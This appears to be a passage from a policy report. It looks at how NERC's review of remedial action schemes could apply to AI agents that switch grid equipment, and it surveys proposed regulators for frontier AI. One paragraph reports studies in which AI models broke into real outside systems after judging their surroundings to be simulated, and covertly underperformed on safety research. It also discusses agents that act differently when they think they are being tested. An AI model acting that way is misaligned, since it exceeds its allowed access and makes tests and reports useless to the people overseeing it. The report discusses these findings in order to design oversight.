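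Such a scheme can fail by doing nothing when a line trips or by cutting output when both lines are healthy. Engineers call a scheme "dependable" if it acts whenever it should and "secure" if it never acts when it shouldn't. The two goals can conflict. For example, adding a second sensor that can trigger the scheme by itself makes a missed event less likely but a false alarm more likely.

### Which machines need approval?

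FERC (2015) approved the current definition of a remedial action scheme. It covers schemes that detect "predetermined" conditions on the grid and automatically correct them, but it has a long list of exclusions, including:

- relays that isolate short circuits
- load shedding by separate relays when frequency or voltage falls
- automatic sequences that run only after a system operator starts them
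- controllers that remotely switch certain voltage-control equipment that operators would otherwise switch by hand

The review excludes sequences that an operator starts, which correspond to "acting after approval" among the four steps of AI autonomy. It therefore mainly covers machines that act without a person's approval.

The definition does not mention AI and depends mostly on what a machine does to the grid. But an AI system may learn when to act from data instead of following written rules. Its owner could then argue that it does not detect "predetermined" conditions and so needs no review.

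NERC's early standards for reviewing these schemes never became enforceable. In Order No. 693, FERC called them "fill in the blank" standards and objected that they gave duties to the wrong bodies (Henneberg and Erwin, *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*). PRC-012-2, which FERC approved in *Order No. 837* (2017), established the first continent-wide review program. The first periodic evaluations under it were due on January 1, 2026 (Texas RE, 2025).

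### How the review works

The text of the standard, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), includes a checklist of what the owner must submit before a new scheme goes into service:

- diagrams of where the scheme is and what it connects to
- the conditions it should detect and the actions it will take
- its detection logic and settings
- studies showing that those actions solve the problem
- studies of what happens if part of the scheme malfunctions
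- an evaluation showing that it will not interfere with other automatic controls
- a procedure for testing it

The submission goes to the area's reliability coordinator, which has four calendar months to review it unless the owner and coordinator agree on another schedule. If the coordinator finds a problem, the owner must resolve it before using the scheme, and the coordinator makes the final decision. A scheme that spans more than one coordinator's area needs approval from each coordinator.

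Reliability coordinators approve individual schemes, not NERC or FERC. NERC gave them the job because they have the widest view of the grid and are less likely than the owner's other business partners to have a stake in the outcome. NERC also recommends a panel of specialists in planning, operations, protection and telecommunications, because a scheme can create risks its owner has not noticed.

The review includes two main tests of what happens when the scheme goes wrong.

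In the false-operation test, engineers assume that one component malfunctions and makes the scheme act for no reason. The grid must remain stable, avoid a cascading outage, and keep its equipment within safe ratings and its voltages within limits. The worst case is often that the scheme carries out all its programmed actions at once. In the power plant example, the grid must withstand suddenly losing 300 MW while both lines are working.

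In the component-failure test, engineers assume that one part of the scheme fails just when the grid needs it. The grid must still perform as well as the planning standards require for the original event. If one broken relay could stop the scheme from cutting the plant's output, the design would fail the test, and the owner could add a second relay. In other cases, the owner can set a scheme to disconnect more than necessary, so that it still disconnects enough if part of it fails.

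A scheme can skip both tests if the coordinator classifies it as "limited impact". It qualifies only if neither a false operation nor a failure to act would cause or contribute to a cascading outage or other serious instability. NERC initially accepted an existing western category as limited impact. That category covered schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of customer demand and less than 1,000 MW of generation, among other conditions.

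Approval brings further duties.

| Duty | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the scheme still works, is safe and does not conflict with others | Planning coordinator, which studies the area's future needs | At least every five years |
| Analyze each operation, and each failure to operate | Owner | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
| Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Owner | Six months |
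| Test the scheme's working equipment and logic | Owner | Every six years, or twelve for limited impact |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | Every twelve months |

Even an unchanged scheme needs the five-year check because the grid around it changes. For example, a scheme that disconnects a particular group of customers will cut more demand as their consumption grows, so a false operation that was once harmless may become dangerous.

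For the functional test, the owner gives the scheme known inputs and confirms that it detects them, selects the correct action and acts in time. Owners can test a large scheme in segments, and they can count a real operation as a test. NERC acknowledges that the six- and twelve-year intervals are longer than some regions had used, but describes them as a balance between the cost of testing and the danger of hidden faults.

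Each time the scheme operates, its owner must determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had harmful side effects.

The owner also needs new approval before changing what the scheme monitors, what it can do or how its logic works, except to correct an existing error. Lowering a trigger from 500 MW to 450 MW does not require approval if nothing else changes. Replacing an old relay with a modern one that performs the same functions does not require it either, but using the modern relay to add new logic does.

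### How people get authority to act

Human operators go through a different process. NERC's standard PER-003 requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Candidates earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. According to NERC's proposal for PER-006-1, that standard also requires companies to train relevant staff on protection systems and remedial action schemes.

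Another standard, TOP-001, gives operators' decisions legal force. Transmission operators must act to keep their area reliable, or instruct others to act. Companies that receive such an instruction must follow it unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

A certificate gives a person wide discretion, including to decide what to do about a combination of failures that nobody foresaw. Approval of a remedial action scheme covers only the conditions and actions that its owner listed. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, could do work that resembles an operator's. But NERC defines a system operator as an "individual", so the agent could not hold a certificate.

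Letting AI systems take the exam would not solve the problem. An exam samples a candidate's knowledge, and examiners can reasonably expect a person who does well to have common sense, recognize an unfamiliar situation and care about the consequences of a mistake. They could not infer the same of an AI system, even if it answered every question correctly. An AI system would need the kind of technical evidence that owners submit for a remedial action scheme, but covering a much wider range of behavior.

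### No standard for AI decisions

No NERC standard requires approval of a tool specifically because it uses AI, and none forbids an AI system from acting alone. Existing duties still apply, so a transmission operator must keep voltages within limits whatever software it uses. It must also record and authorize software changes on its more important control systems. These cybersecurity controls help establish that the software is genuine and protected, but not that its decisions are sound.

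A 2026 post on Energy Central makes the same point about the critical infrastructure protection standards. Almost all of them date from before generative AI became important, so they neither permit nor prohibit it. The post adds that utilities still can't use AI wherever they like, because they have to consider the new risks it brings to systems that monitor or control the grid.

NERC has focused more on AI's benefits than on a process for approving its use. In April 2024 it answered a Department of Energy request for information with *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which lists possible uses such as controlling voltage, restoring power after an outage and automatically adjusting protection settings. NERC called the list preliminary and disclosed that it had drawn on a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information. It promised to monitor risks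 such as cyberattacks but did not propose a way to approve any of these uses. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations created no binding requirements.

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) sets out the latest plans for the security standards, and its summary of recommendations does not include a rule on AI decisions. The roadmap surveyed 34 risks and examined 22 in detail. Its main recommendations for new requirements are stronger login checks and better protection for data crossing public networks. It also gives higher priority to a project on outside cloud services, which could affect AI tools that run on a developer's servers. NERC's draft definitions for computational loads, which PJM reproduces, do not include a rule on AI decisions either.

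The clearest official advice on autonomy comes from outside NERC. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that companies:

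- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision
- make sure that each AI-enabled process can return to conventional automation or manual control
- test AI systems for delays and other effects on safety before using them
- keep training staff to operate the equipment without AI

The guidance also concludes that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. These models can invent plausible but false information, and it may be hard to work out why they made a decision. The guidance objects less to some other kinds of AI, and notes that some modern industrial controllers already run small prediction models for tasks such as detecting faults and balancing loads.

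This advice is not binding, and it conflicts with NERC's suggestion that AI tools could ease a shortage of skilled staff by letting less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. An inexperienced operator would also be less likely to notice a bad recommendation, so requiring a person's approval would provide less protection.

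Some current uses of AI avoid the issue by leaving the decision to people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes tools that perform the advising step of the four by giving its operators information and recommendations in real time.

### The vendor gap

A company that only sells software to a utility is not a user, owner or operator of the bulk-power system, so section 215 does not cover it. If a vendor's AI tool caused a utility to violate a standard, NERC's auditors would deal with the utility, which would face any penalty.

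FERC kept this boundary when it ordered a supply-chain standard in 2016, saying that the standard should not impose duties directly on vendors. The result, CIP-013, requires a utility to have a plan for managing the security risks of products for its more important control systems. The plan must cover how the utility will:

- learn of security incidents and known weaknesses in the vendor's products
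- coordinate its response to incidents with the vendor
- check that software is genuine and unaltered
- control the vendor's remote access, and learn when a vendor's employee should lose access

The utility must include these matters in its purchasing process, but CIP-013 explicitly excludes the contract's terms and whether the vendor obeys them. A vendor could conceal a weakness without either company violating the standard.

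Making the utility responsible makes sense for ordinary equipment because the utility knows its part of the grid, chooses what to install and can test a relay thoroughly before relying on it. It also prevents the utility from blaming a supplier for its own poor choices.

An AI developer may have important information that the utility cannot get through testing, such as how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and what changed in the latest version. CISA advises utilities to demand some of this information by contract, including notice if the vendor discovers that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also recommends that utilities control when AI features are on. A large utility might be able to negotiate such terms, but a small one may have to accept the developer's standard contract. Some proposals for an AI regulator would avoid this problem by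 binding developers directly.

### An illustration: an AI agent that controls voltage

A hypothetical utility controls voltage with 20 devices at 12 substations. Some are capacitors, which raise the voltage when connected, and others are reactors, which lower it. Operators switch these devices about 40 times a day, and the utility wants an AI agent to switch them without operators' approval. The agent uses a general-purpose AI model from an outside developer. It reads measurements from the network and sends commands to the devices.

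Under the current rules, the agent would probably need no review, because they exclude remote switching of voltage-control equipment. The exclusion is reasonable for a controller that connects a capacitor whenever the voltage falls below a fixed level, but it also seems to cover an AI agent whose decisions are much harder to predict. Suppose NERC removed the exclusion for learned systems and sent this agent through the full review.

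| Part of the review | Result for the agent | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Location, equipment and purpose | Passes | None needed |
| Conditions and logic | No meaning for the model, which has no complete list of conditions and responses | A list of permitted commands, with a separate device to block all others |
| Four-month review | Passes if the model stays the same | The developer's commitment to keep that version available |
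| False operation | Passes only if the agent's possible actions are limited | Simulations of the worst commands that the blocking device allows |
| Component failure | Passes for hardware with a suitable backup, but has no meaning for bad judgment | A backup that does not depend on the model |
| Conflict with other schemes | Uncertain | Simulations with neighboring controls, and a record of who else uses the model |
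| Five-year evaluation | Passes, but is too infrequent | Yearly evaluations, and another after any change to the model |
| Functional test | Passes for communications and switching, but cannot cover all the model's decisions | Many simulated cases and a long trial on live data |
| Analysis after operation | Passes on the effects, but "as designed" has no clear meaning | Complete records that let engineers replay a decision |

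The false-operation test can still work, even though nobody can list the agent's reasons for acting. The 20 devices can each be on or off, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Studying all of these in detail under many grid conditions would be impractical. But the utility could put a simple programmed device, a limiter, between the agent and the equipment. If it let the agent change no more than two devices in any 15 minutes, there would be only 211 possible results from a given starting point:

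1 (no change) + 20 (one device changes) + 190 (two devices change) = 211

Engineers could simulate all 211 from many starting points. If the grid could tolerate every result, the reviewer would not need to know why the agent might choose a bad one. The limiter would also have to stop the agent when voltages left a safe range, because the agent could otherwise reach a dangerous combination two devices at a time. The limiter would have fixed logic, so it could pass an ordinary review.

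A limiter cannot make the agent act when it should. If voltage fell and the agent did nothing, an operator or a conventional controller would have to step in. The component-failure test would cover a broken server or communication link, but it was not designed for a model that makes a bad decision while all its parts are working. Running two copies of the model and requiring them to agree would not help much, because both could make the same mistake, so the backup would need to work differently.

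With these protections, the agent might qualify as limited impact. That classification suits a learned system better than the two component tests do, because it depends on the harm a wrong action or a failure to act could cause, whatever the reason for the error. The coordinator would still have to reject the classification if the limiter or backup could not contain the harm.

### What would a good test result prove?

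Reviewers would also want evidence that the agent usually makes good decisions. If an agent makes *n* independent decisions without a dangerous error, engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 such decisions. At 40 decisions a day, that would take just over two years. The real requirement would be higher, because decisions made during the same heat wave, for example, are not independent.

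A simulator could produce 30,000 decisions much faster, but the result would be useful only if the simulated cases resembled real ones and the agent behaved the same way in both settings. Two reports from 2026 cast doubt on the second condition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

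An agent that mistakes the live grid for a simulation might take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Another might perform differently depending on what it believes a task is for, so its test score would poorly predict its performance in operation. Neither finding involved controlling a grid, and they give little reason to expect these problems in a small model trained only to predict voltages. They are much more relevant to an agent that uses a general-purpose model, as the agent in this example does.

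The utility could reduce the problem by running the agent on live measurements while operators kept making the decisions. This would test the agent under real conditions, including faulty data and unusual weather. The agent might still detect that nobody was carrying out its commands, so a successful trial would not prove that it would behave the same way once it had control.

Any such evidence would also apply only to the version the utility tested. Replacing the agent's model should count as a change to its logic and require a new review, even if the developer calls it an upgrade. The developer might release another version before the four-month review ended. The utility would then have to keep using an older version, which it could do only if the developer still supported it.

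The reviewer would also need to consider other utilities. If 30 companies used the same model, each agent might qualify as limited impact by itself, but one flaw could make all of them switch equipment wrongly during the same disturbance. NERC faced a similar problem with small solar plants. The database of remedial action schemes could help if it also recorded which AI model and version each scheme used.

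The agent could therefore pass a suitably revised review for this task. Approval would depend mainly on the limits placed on the agent, with the test results as supporting evidence.

The same approach would be much less useful for emergency load shedding. A limiter that made every false operation harmless would probably also prevent the agent from disconnecting enough customers in an emergency like Ohio's in 2003. Approval would then depend on strong evidence that the agent could recognize the emergency correctly, which is the hardest evidence to obtain. A conventional scheme with a few fixed triggers would be easier to justify.

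### Limiting and withdrawing approval

Approval does not have to cover everything an agent might be able to do. For the voltage agent, a reliability coordinator could set these conditions:

- Task: the agent may switch the 20 listed devices to control voltage, and may send no other commands.
- Operating range: the agent may act alone only while voltages are between 98% and 104% of normal, all major lines are in service and all 12 substations are sending good data.
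- Speed: the agent may change no more than two devices in any 15 minutes.
- Autonomy: outside its operating range, the agent may only advise.
- Version: the utility may not change the model or its instructions without a new review.
- Duration: the approval expires after one year.

The figures are illustrative, and the utility would need to study its own network to choose real ones. The limiter, not the agent, should enforce the operating range, because an agent that misread its situation might also misjudge whether it was allowed to act.

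The utility could earn each step of autonomy for the agent separately. The agent might start by advising operators, then act with their approval while engineers recorded how often operators rejected its choices. A high approval rate would be weak evidence if operators had stopped checking carefully. The utility could test for this by giving them some bad recommendations in a training simulator. Next, the agent could announce each action five minutes in advance and go ahead unless an operator stopped it. That delay might be acceptable for routine voltage control but would be far too long for a fast-moving emergency. The coordinator would then decide whether the agent could act alone.

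Withdrawal would have to be faster than under the existing standard. PRC-012-2 gives an owner six months to submit a plan for correcting a deficiency, although NERC notes that grid operators may need to impose restrictions in the meantime. An agent making 40 decisions a day would make more than 7,000 in that time. The limiter should therefore return control to operators immediately if data stops arriving, voltages leave the permitted range or the agent repeatedly sends forbidden commands. Operators should also be able to turn the agent off at any time.

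Analyzing every action within 120 days would be impractical too. Engineers could instead examine a random sample, along with every blocked command and every case where the voltage moved the wrong way. They would need to save the measurements, the model version and its instructions, because an AI system's explanation of a decision may be inaccurate.

The coordinator could suspend approval for a wider reason, such as a serious error by the same model at another utility, but it would first have to learn about the error. Under the current rules, the developer would have to report the error to NERC or the coordinator only if the developer was a registered entity and a standard required the report.

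Even a well-designed off switch works only if operators are ready to take over. The conditions above would return control to them when a major line failed or measurements became unreliable, which is when their job is hardest. If the agent had handled almost all voltage control for a year, some operators might have had little recent practice. The utility would need to schedule regular manual operation and include sudden handovers in its training.

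## Which self-regulatory bodies have been proposed for AI?

A NERC standard for AI agents on the grid would bind the utilities that used them, not the developers of the underlying models. Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, saw a similar gap across American AI policy. In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he proposed closing it with a NERC-like body for AI developers.

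### A NERC for developers

Covino distinguishes developers, who build AI systems, from deployers, such as banks and hospitals, which use them. The Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024 encouraged rules for deployers but recommended nothing comparable for developers. Covino likens this to making drivers obey the speed limit without requiring carmakers to install reliable brakes.

The article's main example is the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that led Delta to cancel flights in July 2024. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, but Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences. The same could happen with AI agents in healthcare or finance.

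Covino considers voluntary pledges and government purchasing rules too weak for AI, so Congress has to act. Congress could create an ordinary regulator, but a recent attempt in California showed how hard that would be. A state bill, SB 1047, originally included a new division to write and enforce standards for AI developers. Industry opposed the bill, legislators changed it heavily, and the governor vetoed it that September. Covino thinks developers might accept self-regulation to avoid a government regulator.

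Covino suggests that Congress could build a self-regulatory body for AI from the Frontier Model Forum, much as it built on NERC for the electric grid. The Forum is an industry group through which leading AI developers coordinate their work on safety. Under the proposal, a technically competent agency would take FERC's role, and civil society would have a formal voice. Covino concedes that critics would have valid concerns about lax standards and industry influence, and that the grid's system took decades to develop.

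NERC is an awkward example for the first part of this argument because its standards also bind deployers and not their suppliers. Covino's plan copies the way NERC and FERC divide the work but applies it to suppliers.

Covino also cites a Republican bill, supported by industry, to create a private body that would write cybersecurity standards for water utilities. Representative Rick Crawford introduced the bill, the Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act, in April 2024. It follows section 215 closely, with the Environmental Protection Agency in FERC's place. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended. Crawford reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse again if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill shows that the grid's design can attract support in another industry, but support from water utilities is little evidence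 of what AI companies would accept.

### Why the newer plans copy FINRA

Most of the proposals that attracted attention in 2026 are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A firm must join FINRA to trade securities with the public. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was one of the bodies that inspired NERC's redesign in the 1990s.

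Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed the first detailed plan in April. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers to less careful rivals. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would be at a disadvantage for following them. The law would also have to exempt developers' cooperation on these rules from antitrust restrictions on agreements between competitors.

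Like Covino, Thomas would give the job to the Frontier Model Forum. Its rules would cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behavior by AI. Thomas illustrates the process with a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk:

1. The developer has to run further safety tests and submit the results before releasing the model.
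2. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to reduce the risk or cancel the release.
3. If the developer releases the model anyway, the forum can suspend it and impose a fine.

The federal government had meanwhile begun to intervene case by case. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The same month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive and began to find a regulator with settled procedures more appealing than such interventions.

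Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on June 25, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, for the most capable models. Commentators usually describe FARO as a copy of FINRA, but Google's list of examples begins with NERC. Google chose its examples loosely, since they also include the American Medical Association, which does not license doctors.

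Under Google's plan, industry would pay for FARO and a federal agency would supervise it. FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. The article also criticizes Google for helping to define which harms count as AI problems. Google's own summary, Walker's (2026) *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, makes the plan sound milder by describing the audits as "voluntary". Voluntary audits would be a large departure from both NERC and FINRA.

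Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a separate plan on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expects AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain within a few years. Under his plan, leading AI companies would fund a standards body that tested their models for dangerous abilities (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). They would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). Kahn reports that companies would give at least 30 days' notice before release, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports at most 30 days.

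The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down without an antitrust exemption could face serious legal risk.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

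Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal inside the administration (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The new regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its safety standards. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. The report did not specify which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or exactly what the SEC would do.

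At the end of July, Thomas (2026) published a fuller design, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. It sets the membership threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model, which only a handful of models on the market exceeded. The supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

| Plan | Who is bound | What needs approval | Supervisor | Who pays | Who enforces |
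|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covino, 2024 | AI developers | Not specified | An expert federal agency | Not specified | The industry body |
| Thomas, April 2026 | Developers above a size threshold | Release of models with dangerous abilities | A new agency | AI developers | The industry body, possibly alongside the agency |
| Google, June 2026 | Frontier developers | Release, after audits that Google calls voluntary | A federal agency | Industry | FARO checks the audits |
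| Hassabis, July 2026 | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Release in the United States | The federal government | Leading AI developers | The standards body tests models |
| Bessent, July 2026 | Developers of the top models | Undecided | SEC | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thomas, July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Release and internal use | A Commerce Department agency | Computing providers | The industry body, with the agency handling major violations |

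Thomas's April article proposed funding the organization through fees paid by the AI developers it regulated. The July article replaced these fees with a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold much of the budget, and users of foreign models running on American computers would contribute too. NERC's funding is similar, since its costs fall on electricity customers.

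The July plan also covers models that a developer uses only internally. This matters because an unreleased model can be given access to the developer's computers and left to work with little supervision. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover this internal use.

Thomas points out that enforcement is the least developed part of most of these plans. They call for standards before release but do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. Thomas proposes that the organization's staff audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Most disputes would end in a settlement, as they do at NERC, and a developer could appeal a decision to its board, the supervisor and then a federal court.

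The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by three former officials and policy experts, raises two further problems. Outside testers see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release. An independent regulator with no right of access could examine only what companies chose to show it. The science of testing is also unsettled, and a certificate may mean little if the system later changes. The article proposes keeping industry money away from the people who write the standards and spending it on shared testing equipment.

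NERC had an easier start than a self-regulatory body for AI would. Its auditors can demand a company's records because the law requires compliance, and engineers already agreed on how to measure voltage or the distance between a wire and a branch. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a model is deceptive.

### Where the administration's plan stands

The United States had no self-regulatory organization for AI in early December 2026, and the administration had turned to a voluntary agreement.

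After the Bloomberg report, officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models. *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, published by The Information, reported that the order had stalled by August. Thomas argues that mandatory membership and binding rules need a law, so an order could have achieved only part of the plan. Without a law, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect such agreements from antitrust claims, and federal agencies could limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the resulting standards.

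In September the White House chose a looser arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give their safety staff enough authority, hire outside evaluators and have a board committee review the results. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and still opposes federal legislation.

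A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. At a meeting on December 3, it agreed on dates with the six companies. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

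The AI agreement resembles NERC before 2007 in that companies face no legal penalty for breaking their promises. It is weaker in that companies adopt their own internal standards, so two auditors could approve quite different practices. The old NERC published a single set of operating policies, which allowed investigators to list the ones FirstEnergy had broken in 2003. The agreement may still be useful, since outside auditors will learn how these companies work and a later regulator could draw on their findings.

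### Who gets the last word on a rule?

Most of the AI plans call for federal supervision without specifying what the supervisor could do about a bad rule. The SEC and FERC have sharply different powers to deal with one.

| Situation | SEC and FINRA | FERC and NERC |
|---|---|---|
| The private body proposes a rule | The SEC approves major changes in advance. Minor ones take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. | FERC must approve every standard before it becomes binding. |
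| A rule is missing | The SEC can write it. | FERC can order NERC to propose it by a deadline. |
| A rule is too weak | The SEC can change it. | FERC can remand it, or approve it and order a new version. |
| The private body fails in its duties | The SEC can penalize it. | FERC can take action against it. |
| A company breaks a rule | FINRA or the SEC can penalize it. | NERC or FERC can penalize it. |

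Suppose an AI supervisor wants at least 60 days of testing before a model's release, but the industry body proposes 20. A supervisor with the SEC's powers could change the figure to 60 through a public process. One with FERC's powers could only approve the proposal or remand it. If it approved the 20-day rule and ordered a stricter one, developers could test for only 20 days in the meantime. If it remanded the proposal, there would be no minimum. If the industry body came back with 30 days, the supervisor would face the same choice.

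Thomas goes further and misstates the law by writing that FERC "cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response" to an order for a new standard. Section 215(e)(5) lets FERC take "such action as is necessary or appropriate" to make NERC comply with any FERC order that affects it, including an order to submit a standard. FERC can also set a deadline, which makes a missing response easy to prove. It approves NERC's budget, and NERC holds its legal role only because FERC certified it. When industry voters were blocking responses to FERC's directives in 2010, FERC ordered NERC to change its voting rules, and NERC did.

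Thomas has a better point about responses that arrive on time but are too weak. NERC may offer an alternative to what FERC suggested if it works equally well, and engineers can honestly disagree about whether it does. FERC would struggle to justify punishing NERC over such a disagreement, so in practice it would send the standard back. Even a successful punishment would not produce the missing rule, and severe penalties are hard to use. The electricity customers who fund NERC could end up paying a fine, and FERC has no other organization ready to take over if it withdraws NERC's certification.

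For AI, Thomas would combine the two sets of powers. The supervisor could order the organization to propose a rule by a deadline set in law, and could issue its own rule if the response was inadequate. The SEC rarely rewrites FINRA's rules, so this power would probably work mainly as a threat. Developers would have a reason to write a serious rule themselves if officials would otherwise be likely to write one without them. But a hostile administration could misuse this power, so Thomas would limit it to the organization's assigned subjects and require public comment, stated reasons and court review.

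A supervisor must understand rules to make good use of a power to rewrite them. Thomas says the SEC has unmatched experience supervising self-regulatory organizations but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Kahn gives another reason to choose the SEC, mistakenly calling it the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise such organizations. Section 215 gives FERC the same kind of authority over NERC.

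Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI has relevant experience, but its position is uncertain. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and observers believed the office had lost influence in disputes between agencies.

The two Thomas articles also differ on how quickly rule changes could take effect. The first would let minor changes, such as an updated test, take effect immediately unless the supervisor objected. The second says the supervisor must approve all new rules, because the Constitution limits the power of private bodies to make law. If that requirement covers updated tests, an AI regulator would lose some of the speed that made FINRA an attractive model and would work more like NERC.

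### A government regulator instead

Congress could avoid the question of who edits the industry's rules by having a government agency write them. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals that would roughly do this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

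| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast abilities grow |

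The MONITOR Act is the closest government equivalent to what Hassabis proposes, since both would eventually make release depend on passing a review, though different bodies would conduct it. The SAFE AI draft directly addresses the access problem by having evaluators work inside a company, so they would not need an invitation for each release.

AI developers have also suggested a larger role for government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a framework like the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* emphasizes existing government measures, including CAISI's tests of models before release and several state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that OpenAI would turn recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into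 a national framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

Thomas accepts that Congress could, in theory, give an agency the advantages of a self-regulatory organization by charging industry for the agency's costs, letting it pay market salaries and exempting it from the usual rulemaking procedures. But the plan assumes that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Thomas adds that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these features together.

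The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, funds itself through charges on those banks and sets its own salary scale. Its salaries are nowhere near $1 million, so hiring top engineers would still be difficult. But since a government agency can also be funded by industry, such funding is not a reason to prefer a private body.

The other main argument for a private body is political independence. Thomas expects the president to control any federal supervisor, now that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. A private board would be harder to control, which could slow political interference. It could not prevent interference under Thomas's plan, however, because the supervisor could veto board candidates, reject the organization's rules and write its own.

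Some proposals fall between these two courses. California's SB 813 would have a state commission license private organizations to verify AI companies' safety, and companies that passed would gain some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that careless developers could stay out because participation would be voluntary. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* expects self-regulation to develop even without a new law, through industry bodies that audit their members and can expel them or withdraw their certificates. It identifies antitrust law as the main constraint and suggests that the government could support these bodies by favoring certified companies in its purchases.

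### Approving a model or approving its authority?

None of these proposed bodies would decide how far an AI system may act on its own in a power grid, a water system or other critical infrastructure. The proposals that require approval require it for the AI model, usually before release. CISA's guidance on AI in industrial equipment does address autonomy, but it is advisory and doesn't make any regulator responsible for approving systems.

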